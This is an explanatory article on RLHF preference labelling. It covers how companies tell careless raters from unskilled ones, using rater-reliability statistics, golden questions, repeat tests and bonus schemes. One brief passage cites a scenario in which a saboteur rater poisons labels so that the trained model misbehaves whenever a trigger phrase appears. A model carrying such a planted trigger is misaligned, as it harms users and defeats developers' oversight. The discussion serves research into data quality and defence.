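# Telling unwilling raters from unable raters when collecting human preference data

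## Preference labels and the two ways a rater can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A company starts with a model that can already follow requests and hires people, called raters, to compare pairs of answers. It uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. Developers use RLHF for qualities they cannot write down as a rule, such as tact or a readable style.

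Some of the raters' choices are bad. A rater may not have tried to judge the pair, or may have tried but lacked the knowledge to judge it well. These two failures can look the same in a finished dataset, but they need different fixes.

### From a label to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates differences of style with a prompt from a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer curtly tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the panic normal and suggests one practice run and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. A rater who picks the warmer answer produces a preference label, which records that the rater chose that answer over the other for this prompt.

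Many projects ask raters for more detail than which answer is better. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters choose among six grades, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and justify the choice in a sentence or two. Raters could also reject both answers as invalid. Training commonly reduces such grades to a record of which answer won.

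Training a reward model takes a great many of these records. Wang and colleagues released 40,476 labelled pairs from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Meta gathered over a million human comparisons for the model described in *Llama 2* (2023). In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People checked only a small part, and language models checked the rest using the human labels as a guide.

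Lambert says that academic studies find machine-made preference labels about as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. However, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and only labels of the highest quality can improve them further. If so, the pairs still worth giving to a person are increasingly the hard ones, which a willing rater may well be unable to judge.

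To get from labels to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that links the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, to the chance that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference r_A − r_B is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance that the rater picks A, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%, so a large margin means an easy pair. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference counts. In training, the company has the labels but not the scores, so it searches for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. In its standard form, this calculation doesn't account for who gave a label or whether that person read the answers.

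The formula also makes bad raters harder to identify, because at a margin of 1, 27% of labels go to the lower-scoring answer even if no rater has failed. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret the probability as the share of a whole population that prefers A, with each label a random draw from that population. Under that interpretation, the 27% of labels come from people who hold the minority view.

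### Unwilling and unable

An unwilling rater could judge a pair of answers but does not make the effort. For example, a programmer with ten years of experience is asked to compare two short Python functions, one of which skips the last item in a list. She would spot the mistake within a minute if she read them, but this is her ninetieth pair of the day, and she clicks the left-hand answer without reading either.

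An unable rater tries to choose the better answer but lacks the knowledge, skill, time or tools that the comparison requires. For example, a careful rater with no medical training might see two answers about whether a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, can safely start the antibiotic clarithromycin. One answer says yes in orderly, confident paragraphs. The other correctly warns, in two clumsy sentences, that the antibiotic can raise digoxin in the blood to a toxic level. The rater reads both twice, cannot tell which is medically correct, and picks the first because it sounds more like a doctor wrote it.

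In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list the two problems as separate weaknesses of the method: "Humans make simple mistakes due to limited time, attention, or care" and "Humans cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well". They classed the first as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF can deal with it, and the second as fundamental, meaning that fully solving the problem would take a method that is no longer RLHF. As evidence for the second, they cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose raters missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries despite having unlimited time.

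That division closely but not exactly matches the one between unwilling and unable raters. Casper and colleagues also list common misconceptions among the causes of simple mistakes, and raters can't correct those by taking more care. The hard tasks that worry them most are ones no human can do, such as checking the work of a superhuman model. A pharmacist, by contrast, could settle the digoxin pair in seconds. Often, as here, a rater is unable to judge a pair because it went to the wrong person.

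Ability therefore depends on both the rater and the pair. The programmer would understand digoxin no better than the layman does, but he may be an excellent judge of the two answers about the presentation. Wang and colleagues recruited on this principle. They wanted raters with a relevant degree for pairs about science and engineering, software work experience for pairs about code, and fluency for pairs in other languages. Their standards for general pairs were lower.

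Whether a rater is able to judge a response also depends on the tools the rules allow. Liu, Zeng and colleagues required their raters to fact-check with a search engine and to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in doubt, but the raters made the final judgment. Wang and colleagues encouraged web searches and forbade help from language models. A rater who cannot work out what code does by reading it might therefore be able to judge it under the first set of rules but not the second, even though her knowledge and willingness are the same.

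Time is the only item that doesn't fit clearly into one category. A rater is unable if the pair needs five minutes and the screen closes after ninety seconds, even if she works as hard as she can. She is unwilling if she is allowed five minutes but takes one because taking longer would lose her money. An observer would see a hurried label in either case.

### Why effort drops

Calling a rater "unwilling" is not an accusation. Casper and colleagues list dull work, fading attention and time pressure among the causes of careless labels, and add that raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which rewards cutting corners. In a small model of this incentive by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a rater's benefit is the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort, and that cost rises with the effort rate η, the share of pairs she reads and judges. The company cannot see η. If it pays a flat fee for every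 label, reading brings the rater extra work and no extra money, so within the model her best choice is to read nothing. Many real raters read anyway, out of conscience, curiosity or fear of dismissal, but the incentive not to remains, and a quota of pairs per hour strengthens it.

In the same model, a pair that the rater skips is labeled by a coin flip. With η at 0.8 and a margin of 1, the better answer wins about 68% of the time instead of 73%. The coin flip is a simplification, because a rater who always clicks on the left, or always on the longer answer, spends just as little effort but produces labels with a pattern. The opening pages of *How Humans Help LLMs* give both exhaustion and lack of expertise as reasons for poor labels, but its model has a single parameter, η, for how often the rater commits to a pair, and no separate one for how much she knows.

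The same rater can fail in both ways in one morning. Suppose the programmer reads her first fifty pairs carefully, then tires and labels a long one about database design without really reading it, though she could have judged it. The next prompt is the one about digoxin. It interests her, and she works at it for several minutes but gets it wrong. Her record now holds an unwilling label and an unable one. One failure may also lead to the other, since a rater who has learned that effort does not help her on medical pairs has less reason to make any. So "unwilling" and "unable" describe a rater at work on a particular pair, and it is misleading to use them as permanent descriptions of people.

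### Labels that surprise for other reasons

A surprising label may come from a rater who has not failed. Somebody might prefer the curt answer about the presentation because she finds sympathy from a machine irritating, and no expert could correct her. This is legitimate disagreement between careful, competent people who value different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a related case in which raters understand the instruction differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third something to act on. They would represent the differences in values, but rewrite the instructions to address differences in interpretation. Some companies leave the interpretation open on purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that the AI company Anthropic, in its 2022 work, let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless"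 as they saw fit. The company did not filter raters by agreement and banned only a small number who supplied very poor data.

A saboteur, by contrast, has the skill and makes the effort. Casper and colleagues describe a rater who prefers the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, so that the finished model misbehaves when given that phrase. In 2023 they thought it was unclear how feasible this attack would be.

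### What each failure calls for

Remedies for an unwilling rater address motive and working conditions. They include better pay, pay that depends on quality, lower quotas, shorter sessions, checks that catch skipped pairs, and, as a last resort, removal. Casper and colleagues recommend better working conditions and quality assurance for careless mistakes. An unable rater needs training, a search engine or a way to run the code, more time per pair, or a colleague with the right background to take over.

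A company that confuses unwilling raters with unable ones spends money without fixing the problem. Doubling the layman's fee won't teach him what clarithromycin does to digoxin, and the programmer will click through a Python course just as she clicks through her rating tasks. Dismissal can be the most expensive mistake, because a company that removes the layman over his medical labels also loses a conscientious judge of everything else. Careful people are hard to replace, and people with expertise are even harder to replace. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* calls it notoriously challenging to hire raters who can judge long answers.

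A wrong diagnosis does more harm because contracts are short. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data supplier as delivering labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. A small contract costs around half a million dollars, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A buyer who spends the first three weeks tightening checks on raters who were already doing their best has used up half the contract period.

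The remedies for unwilling and unable raters overlap. More time per pair helps both a hurried expert and a struggling beginner, and higher pay may attract better-qualified raters as well as motivate existing ones. Wang and colleagues used recruitment standards against "under-qualified" raters and quality control against "under-performing" ones. But raters can perform poorly because they are either unable or unwilling, so a check on performance will remove both kinds.

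### Why the labels seldom settle it

When raters sort photographs into cats and dogs, almost every picture has an agreed answer, so a rater who keeps getting it wrong is easy to spot. Preference pairs, by contrast, typically have no "true label", as Liu, Wang and colleagues observe, because raters may legitimately differ. Lambert similarly notes that the winning answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative, so both answers may be right or both may be wrong.

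Agreement between raters is a poor measure of rater quality. If two careful raters independently judge a pair of answers with a margin of 1 under the Bradley-Terry model, each picks the better answer about 73% of the time, so they agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. If one of them is replaced by someone who flips a coin, agreement falls to 50%. At a margin of 3, two careful raters would agree 91% of the time, while a careful rater and a coin-flipper would still agree 50% of the time. But no one knows the margin in advance, so no one knows what agreement rate to expect from careful raters.

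Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates from three early RLHF projects, some between raters and some between raters and researchers. The rates ranged from 63% to 77%. Raters who were always careful would produce the same rates if every pair had a margin between 1.1 and 1.9, but so would a partly careless workforce labeling easier pairs.

A company also can't judge a rater by how the finished model turns out, because it pools each rater's labels with those of many others, and often with machine-made ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that the model's results are a late and noisy measure of what any one person did.

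Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for every pair and kept the three that were closest together. If those three differed by more than two points on the scale, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Disagreement over a subjective task is legitimate, but missing something important is a failure, which might come from haste or ignorance. Dropping the pair protects the dataset in every case, but it doesn't help the company decide which raters to pay more, which to train and which to leave alone.

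## What statistical models can infer from the labels alone

A company that has only the labels can see who agreed with whom, how often, and on which pairs. Since the 1970s, statisticians have used such records to estimate how reliable each rater is. Their methods are good at finding raters whose labels carry little information. Finding out why is harder, and the best clue is how a rater's accuracy differs between easy and hard pairs.

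### Error rates without an answer key

Observers make errors when they fill in a patient's medical record, and often nobody knows the true entry. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway.

Statistical models can infer raters' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carla label the same large set of pairs, that every pair has one right answer, and that their mistakes are independent. Each rater's accuracy can be written as (1 + s)/2, where s is 0 for someone who guesses at random and 1 for someone who is always right. Two raters then agree on a share (1 + s₁s₂)/2 of the pairs. If Ann and Ben agree on 74% of them, Ann and Carla on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 56%, the products of their s values are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that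 involve Ann and dividing by the third gives the square of her s, 0.64, so her s is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Carla.

For larger groups of raters, Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with a provisional answer for every item, often the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. With this weighting, a rater with 90% accuracy outweighs five raters with 60% accuracy who all disagree with her.

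When raters choose between two answers, two numbers determine a rater's table of error rates. α is how often she picks the left-hand answer when it is better, and β is how often she picks the right-hand answer when that one is better. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, combine the two into a spammer score, (α + β − 1)². A perfect rater scores 1. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer has α = 1 and β = 0, so she scores 0, as does a rater who flips a coin.

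Plain accuracy would be a worse guide. If the left-hand answer were better in 80% of the pairs, the programmer would be right 80% of the time without reading anything. A rater who has misread the scale and always marks the worse answer is never right, but his score is 1 because the company can reverse his labels and use them all. Raykar and Yu stress that a rater with low accuracy is not necessarily a spammer.

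They wanted to remove raters who cost money and add no information. In a simulation with 5 good raters and 100 spammers, their algorithm identified almost 90% of the spammers, against about 40% for the EM algorithm with a simple cut-off. But they define spammers by their labels, not their motives. A spammer may not look at the items, may not understand the criteria, or may be a bot. Partial failures are also ambiguous. Suppose every pair has a clear right answer. One rater reads half the pairs, gets all of those right, and flips a coin for the rest. Another reads every pair and gets a quarter of them wrong. Both have α = β = 0.75 and a score of 0.25. Collecting more labels would only make the estimates of these figures more precise, which would not distinguish the two raters.

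The method also depends on raters making their mistakes independently. Suppose five laymen and a pharmacist label a batch of pairs like the one about digoxin, and the laymen all trust the answer that sounds like a doctor's. They are relying on a surface cue, a feature that is easy to see but is not itself quality. The majority vote is then wrong, the algorithm starts from the wrong answers, and it estimates the highest error rates for the pharmacist. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) describes a related weakness. Models of this kind typically have two solutions, one in which the raters are mostly right and a mirror image in which they are mostly wrong. The paper adds a constraint that excludes the mirror image by assuming the raters are mostly right. That assumption is reasonable for most raters on most pairs, but agreement alone can't confirm it.

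### Allowing for hard and easy items

Item response theory, the statistics of standardised tests, gives each question a difficulty as well as giving each candidate an ability. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, adapted the idea to labels with no answer key. In their model, called GLAD, the chance that a rater labels an item correctly depends on her ability a multiplied by the item's easiness b:

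$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-ab}}$$

When b is close to zero, every rater is right about half the time. As b grows, the accuracy of every rater with positive ability approaches 100%, so even weak raters get the easiest items right. In one of their simulations, all raters labeled the easy images correctly, but good raters were right on 95% of the hard images and bad raters on only 54%. GLAD inferred the wrong label for 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model, which has no term for difficulty, and 11.2% for a majority vote.

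The bad raters in that simulation fail only on hard items, as an unable rater might. Someone who skips items would miss easy ones too, and GLAD has no separate term for skipping. An ability of zero can mean that a rater cannot tell the options apart or that she is rushing and answering at random. A negative ability can mean malice or what Whitehill and colleagues call "a consistent misunderstanding".

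Han and colleagues combine item difficulty with the table of error rates and add a guessing rate. This rate is a property of the item, as in a multiple-choice exam where every candidate has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, so it doesn't describe the programmer on her ninetieth pair, whose guessing doesn't depend on the question. One of their datasets also shows that disagreement reveals little about effort. Five dentists rated thousands of X-rays for early tooth decay. They agreed surprisingly little and differed widely in how often they reported decay.

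### Two raters with the same score

With preference labels, the margin can measure how easy a comparison is, which offers a way to separate skipping from weak judgment. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) give two formulas for a rater who falls short of the Bradley-Terry model in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

One is the coin-flip mixture already described. If a careful rater would pick the better answer with probability p, one who judges a share η of the pairs and guesses on the rest picks it with probability

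$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The alternative is a temperature model. Here the rater considers every pair, but the difference between the answers affects her less than it should. Her accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \times \text{margin}}}$$

where θ runs from 0 (pure guessing) to 1 (the ordinary Bradley-Terry model). This is the GLAD formula with θ as ability and the margin as easiness.

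A rater with η = 0.5 and another with θ = 0.47 are both right about 62% of the time on pairs with a margin of 1, so nobody could tell them apart on those pairs. Their accuracy on easier pairs is as follows.

| Margin | Careful rater | Flips a coin on half the pairs (η = 0.5) | Judges every pair weakly (θ = 0.47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 72% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 80% |
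| 4 | 98% | 74% | 87% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 75% | 94% |

A rater who flips a coin on half of the pairs will average at most 75% accuracy, however easy the pairs are. If a rater is trying but judges poorly, his accuracy can approach 100% as the differences between responses become more obvious.

At a margin of 4, the coin-flipper would judge about 44 of 60 pairs correctly and the weak judge about 52. By the usual normal approximation, about 60 pairs are enough for a test with a 5% chance of misclassifying the coin-flipper as a weak judge and an 80% chance of correctly classifying the weak judge. At a margin of 2, the same test would need nearly 1,600 pairs.

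Easy pairs alone are not enough. A rater who flips a coin on only 24% of the pairs would also score 87% at a margin of 4. On hard pairs, with a margin of 1, she would score 68% and the weak judge 62%, but it takes nearly 400 such pairs to detect that difference. A company can reduce the work by using pairs so easy that anyone who reads them gets them right, such as a sensible answer paired with an answer to a different question. Errors on those pairs measure only skipping. Once the company knows η, it can use the harder pairs to work out how well a rater judges when she does read.

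To do any of this, the company has to know which pairs are easy. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest choosing the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain and using them as golden questions, which are ordinary-looking pairs with an agreed answer that the company mixes into the work to test the rater. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, the reward model matched over 90% of the human labels on the most certain tenth of the pairs. A pair that divides careful people evenly can't test a rater, because a thoughtful choice looks the same as a random one. However, a reward model that has learned to favour length may be most certain about pairs in which the better answer is also longer, and a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass.

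### Does the shape of the curve show the cause?

Liu, Cai and colleagues describe both η and θ as the rater's level of commitment. Interpreting η as effort and θ as skill would be wrong in some ordinary cases.

A rater who glances at every pair for ten seconds will catch large differences and miss small ones. Her labels follow the temperature curve, so she looks like a weak judge, although she could judge well if she slowed down. Conversely, a conscientious rater can look careless. Suppose he judges half of the pairs as well as anybody, with accuracy p, but the other half are about medicine, and he has to guess even after reading them carefully. His overall accuracy is 1/2 + 0.5(p − 1/2), the same as that of an equally able rater who flips a coin on half the pairs. Making the medical pairs easier by a pharmacist's standard doesn't help him, because he can't see the margin in the digoxin pair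 that is huge to a pharmacist.

The easy pairs therefore have to be easy for this rater. A company can choose pairs that require no special knowledge, or it can check the rater's accuracy by subject. The conscientious rater's errors would all be in medicine, whereas errors from skipping would normally appear in every subject. This pattern is only suggestive, because a rater may skip just the pairs she finds hard or dull.

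Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, show that labels can reveal differences in what raters know. For each of 240 photographs, they asked 40 raters whether it contained a duck. Some photographs showed geese or grebes, and others showed no clear bird. From the yes-or-no labels alone, their model found roughly three groups: raters who picked out only ducks, raters who also counted grebes, and raters who counted both grebes and geese. It also found a few outliers who agreed with nobody.

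A shared, specific mistake such as counting grebes as ducks is good evidence that raters looked at the pictures. Such errors consistently favour the same feature, whereas flipping a coin produces errors with no consistent direction. Welinder and colleagues explain the outliers by pointing to the small share of online workers who submit poor labels in the hope of still getting paid. That may well be right, but a rater with an unusual misunderstanding would also agree with nobody. Their model uses a single noise term for each rater to cover differences in both eyesight and attention.

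Shared mistakes are also weaker evidence of effort when the labels are preferences. Raters who mistake a grebe for a duck must have looked at the bird, but raters who always choose the longer answer may sincerely equate length with thoroughness or may have found the same shortcut.

### Comparison with an expert

Companies often have an expert relabel some of a rater's pairs and count how often the two agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues worked out how much this can reveal about η. For example, a company might want to distinguish a rater who judges at least 95% of her pairs properly from one who judges 80% or fewer properly.

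The expected agreement again depends on how close the pairs are. Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A, and let p_e be the chance that the expert does. The quantity c = 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2) is 1 when both are certain to choose the same answer and 0 when either is evenly split. It is negative when they lean opposite ways. If c̄ is the average of c over all the pairs, the rater and the expert agree at a rate of

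$$\frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

At a margin of 1, where two careful people agree on about 61% of pairs (c̄ = 0.21), a rater who reads only 80% of the pairs would agree with the expert 58.5% of the time. Distinguishing her from a careful rater, with the same 5% and 80% standards as before, takes about 3,300 checked labels. At a margin of 3, she would agree with the expert 83% of the time, compared with 91% for a careful rater, and about 110 checked labels are enough.

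Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the fewest checked labels any test would need to keep its errors reasonably low on four real datasets. Three datasets (PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra) required between 100 and 500 labels per rater, because most of their pairs are close calls. Skywork required far fewer, because most of its preferences are clear. These figures are optimistic because the test uses the true preference probability of every pair, which no company knows. A weekly check of a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would mean examining several hundred of them. A company that could afford to have experts check that many could have them do the labeling instead, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

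The formula has a further limitation that more checking can't remove, because agreement depends only on the product of c̄ and η. A rater who reads half of his pairs (η = 0.5) and whose careful judgments match the expert's closely (c̄ = 0.8) agrees with the expert 70% of the time. So does a rater who reads every pair (η = 1) but whose judgments match the expert's only loosely (c̄ = 0.4). If the company assumes c̄ = 0.8 for both, it will wrongly conclude that the second rater skips half of his pairs.

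### Showing the same pair twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose the repeat test as a cheaper alternative. The company gives a rater some pairs twice and checks whether her two labels for each pair match. Since she is compared only with herself, differences in taste between people don't affect the result, and the company doesn't have to pay an expert.

In their model, the rater pays attention to a repeated pair with probability η. Her two labels then match except with probability δ/2, where δ is the chance that she is undecided enough to guess. With probability 1 − η she flips a coin both times, and two coin flips match half the time. Adding the two cases gives the overall match rate:

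$$\eta\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right) + \frac{1 - \eta}{2} = \frac{\eta(1 - \delta)}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the rate is 86%. A company that knows δ can calculate η from the rate. In numerical comparisons on two of the datasets, the repeat test made fewer errors than the best possible expert comparison over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest on PKU, where close calls are most common.

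The formula assumes that a rater is either attentive to a pair both times she sees it or careless both times. That makes sense if her attention depends mainly on the pair, for instance if she always skips long answers. But if the showings are an hour apart and her attention comes and goes, she may well read the pair once and skip it once, and then her labels match only by chance. If attention on the two showings is independent, η in the formula becomes η². A rater who reads 80% of her pairs, and always gives the same label to a pair when she reads it, would then match herself 82% of the time instead of 90%, and the company would conclude that she reads only 64% of her pairs.

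The method also requires δ to be small and known, because only the product η(1 − δ) can be estimated from the match rate. A perfectly steady rater who reads 80% of her pairs matches herself 90% of the time, and so does a rater who reads every pair but is undecided on a fifth of them. Many unable raters are like the second rater, in that they try hard, cannot tell which response is better and pick differently the next time.

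Whether δ is small depends on where the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model comes from. Liu, Wang and colleagues interpret a 73% preference as a split in the population, in which case each careful rater can hold a steady view. If the 73% instead described how often one person chose the same answer over repeated showings, a fully attentive rater would match herself only 61% of the time at a margin of 1, and δ would be about 0.79. A steady view is plausible for a matter of taste, such as whether to prefer the warm or the curt answer about the presentation, but less plausible for a beginner comparing two programs she barely understands.

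Other raters pass the test when they shouldn't. The layman who trusts whichever answer sounds like a doctor's will choose it on both showings. His match rate of 100% is a fair sign that he isn't guessing, but his labels are consistently wrong, and more repeats won't reveal the mistake. A rater who always clicks on the longer answer also matches herself every time, so the formula gives η = 1 even though she hasn't read the answers. The same happens with a rater who always clicks on the left, if the answers keep their positions. If the company swaps them for the second showing, her match rate falls to zero and she is easy to catch.

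Swapping positions does not detect raters who always pick the longer answer. The company could add very easy pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better, but it would have to guess in advance which shortcut raters are using. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tie bonuses to the results of such monitoring, which would give raters a reason to look for shortcuts that it misses.

### Noise or another point of view

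A repeat test can't show whether a steady dissenter is mistaken or holds a minority view. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) addresses this problem with information about who the raters are. Its model sorts raters into groups, for example by age or gender, and allows each group its own true label for each item. On any item, a rater either gives her group's label or "spams", and each rater has her own rate of spamming. The model attributes dissent to the group if several members share it, and is more likely to count it as spam if only one member dissents.

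Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group. Its estimates of how often each rater gave a genuine label correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that assumes one true label for everyone. A company using MACE could thus mistake a group with different views for bad raters.

The approach needs many labels per item when a group is small. Five labels per item were enough to recover the view of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, but fifteen were not enough for a 10% minority. Preference datasets rarely have that many labels for each pair, and the three to five that Wang and colleagues collected for HelpSteer3 would be enough only for large groups.

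Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels produced better predictions than training on MACE's labels or the raw ones when raters were grouped by age, gender or education, but not by race. For offensiveness, NUTMEG's labels made no significant difference. The researchers found that many disagreements about offensiveness came from ambiguous sarcasm or individual attitudes to swearing, which don't follow demographic lines.

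NUTMEG does not separate unwilling from unable raters, because it assumes that a rater who tries always gives her group's true label. Ivey and colleagues call the chance of not spamming "competence", but in the model a rater can be incompetent only by not trying. They acknowledge that their "spam" includes every deviation from the correct label, deliberate or not. Conversely, the model treats a mistake that a whole group shares as that group's true label. If a company grouped its raters by medical training, the laymen's common error about digoxin would become the true label for their group.

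### Users who compare two models

Repeat tests and golden questions are possible only when a company controls what raters see. Chatbot companies also collect preference labels from users, by occasionally showing two answers to a user's own question and asking which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate each user's attentiveness from these choices. Two models of different strength write the answers, and the company records how often each user prefers the stronger model's answer.

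Let μ be the stronger model's win rate among fully attentive users. Under the coin-flip mixture, a user chooses the stronger model with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). If μ is 0.74, a user with η = 0.98 chooses it about 37 times in 50, and one with η = 0.2 about 27 times.

The choices alone don't determine both μ and η. If the stronger model wins 60% of all comparisons, μ could be 0.6 with everyone fully attentive, or μ could be 1 with everyone at an η of 0.2. Cai and Li show that the two explanations predict exactly the same labels. To choose between them, the company needs outside information, such as a prior belief that the models are not that far apart, or a few tens of comparisons that its own engineers or language experts have judged carefully.

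Cai and Li tested the method with simulated users, whose attentive choices came from a reward model and whose careless choices were random. They trained a language model on the labels of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, without training a separate reward model. When μ was 0.74, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 60% to 64%. When the same model wrote both answers, μ was 0.5 and attentive users were indistinguishable from careless ones. Filtering then left the win rate at 59%, although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

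These results concern only attention, since inattention was the only way the simulated users could fail. A real user who likes the weaker model's curt style would seem careless however closely she read. Cai and Li also assume that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. That is reasonable for a user who wants help with the tone of an email, but much less so for a patient who asks whether she can take clarithromycin with digoxin, since she is asking because she doesn't know.

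## Payment schemes that lead raters to reveal effort or skill

Under a flat fee, a rater earns the same whether she reads a pair, guesses, or can't judge it. A company can change the payment rule to give her a reason to read the pair or to admit that she can't judge it, which makes her labels more informative.

### Hidden action and hidden type

Economists distinguish two things that an employer can't observe. Hidden action is what a worker does on the job, such as how many pairs she actually reads, and it is the problem with an unwilling rater. Hidden type is what she brings to the job, such as how much pharmacology she knows, and it is the problem with an unable one.

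*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) models both effort and skill. A rater who makes no effort is right half the time. With full effort she reaches her maximum proficiency, which differs from person to person. Suppose the programmer can reach 95% on Python and 55% on drug interactions. A bonus could raise her accuracy from 50% to 95% on the Python pairs, but to at most 55% on the drug interaction pairs, because money doesn't raise her maximum.

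Dasgupta and Ghosh use a screening test to check raters' skill before the work begins. David Evans of the online education company Udacity pointed out to them that students who grade each other's homework may do their best on the screening exercise, to earn the right to grade, and then put in less effort. A good result shows what a rater can do when she tries, so the payment scheme has to give her a reason to keep up that effort.

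### A bonus for passing a test

Liu, Wang and colleagues study hidden action as a contract between a company and a rater, as do Liu, Cai and colleagues. The company announces a payment rule, and the rater then chooses her effort rate η. She takes the job only if it leaves her at least as well off as her best alternative. Extra effort never gets easier as she does more of it, so moving from 95% of pairs to 96% is at least as hard for her as moving from 50% to 51%. The company gains the value of the data minus the pay.

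If the company could see η, it would name the level it wanted and pay a fixed wage that just covered the effort. Economists call this outcome the first-best. In practice, the company sees only n checked labels, perhaps from golden questions, expert comparison or the repeat test. It has to tie pay to a noisy score, so a diligent rater sometimes loses money through bad luck. Raters who dislike risk want compensation for that, so the company falls short of the first-best.

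Companies usually pay raters a base salary plus a bonus for passing a test made up of golden questions. Suppose a rater correctly answers every golden question she reads, flips a coin on any pair she skips, and needs 85% to pass. If she reads 70% of her pairs, she will score 85% on average. To have a 99% chance of the bonus, she needs to read about 83% of her pairs if there are 100 golden questions, 75% if there are 1,000, and 72% if there are 10,000. Adding golden questions makes the test more accurate, but it also lets her reduce her reading closer to 70%. If the company raises the pass mark, she will adjust her effort again.

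How close the rater's effort gets to the pass mark determines how fast the company's shortfall shrinks as n grows. Reading a little more improves her chance of the bonus only if her score might land near the mark, so the gain from extra effort, plotted against η, is a bell curve centred near the mark. As n grows, the bell's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and its peak rises in proportion to √n, while the effort of reading one more pair stays the same. She stops about √(log n) bell-widths above the mark, where the gain has fallen enough to only just offset that effort. Her chance of failing there is proportional to 1/√(n log n), and so is the company's shortfall. If her effort stayed a fixed distance above the mark, her chance of failing would shrink exponentially.

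Pay that rises in a straight line with the score does better than a pass-or-fail bonus. Every pair the rater reads raises her expected pay by the same amount, so she has no pass mark to stay just above. Luck still affects her pay, but the variance of her average score over n checked labels falls in proportion to 1/n, and the shortfall falls at the same rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no payment rule can improve on that rate. Going from 100 checked labels to 1,000 cuts the shortfall to a tenth under linear pay and to about a quarter under a pass-or-fail bonus. These figures compare only rates of improvement, so either scheme might do better with only a few dozen checks.

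The shortfall also depends on how informative each check is. Suppose the target is η = 0.8 and a rater contradicts herself on 1% of repeated pairs when she is attentive. By the formula of Liu, Wang and colleagues, the company would need more than fifty times as many checks with expert comparison on pairs with a margin of 1 as with the repeat test to get equally close to the first-best.

These results depend on raters disliking risk. For a rater who cares only about her average pay, linear pay reaches the first-best with a single check, provided the company can set the amounts freely. Shah and Zhou (2014) argue in *Double or Nothing* that online workers come close to caring only about average pay. They do tens to hundreds of tasks a day, each worth a few tens of cents, so luck averages out. That is plausible for small tasks but less so for a weekly bonus that decides whether someone can pay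 the rent. Setting the amounts freely may mean fining raters who score badly, and Shah and Zhou note that online work platforms don't allow penalties.

Neither contract deals well with an unable rater. Suppose the layman reads every medical pair and gets 70% of them right. If a test has 100 medical golden questions and a pass mark of 85%, his chance of passing is below one in a thousand. Within the model, he should stop reading because the effort earns him almost nothing, so the bonus makes an unable rater unwilling as well. Linear pay gives him only a weak incentive to read, because reading raises his accuracy by 20 percentage points over guessing, while it might raise a pharmacist's by nearly 50.

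### Double or nothing

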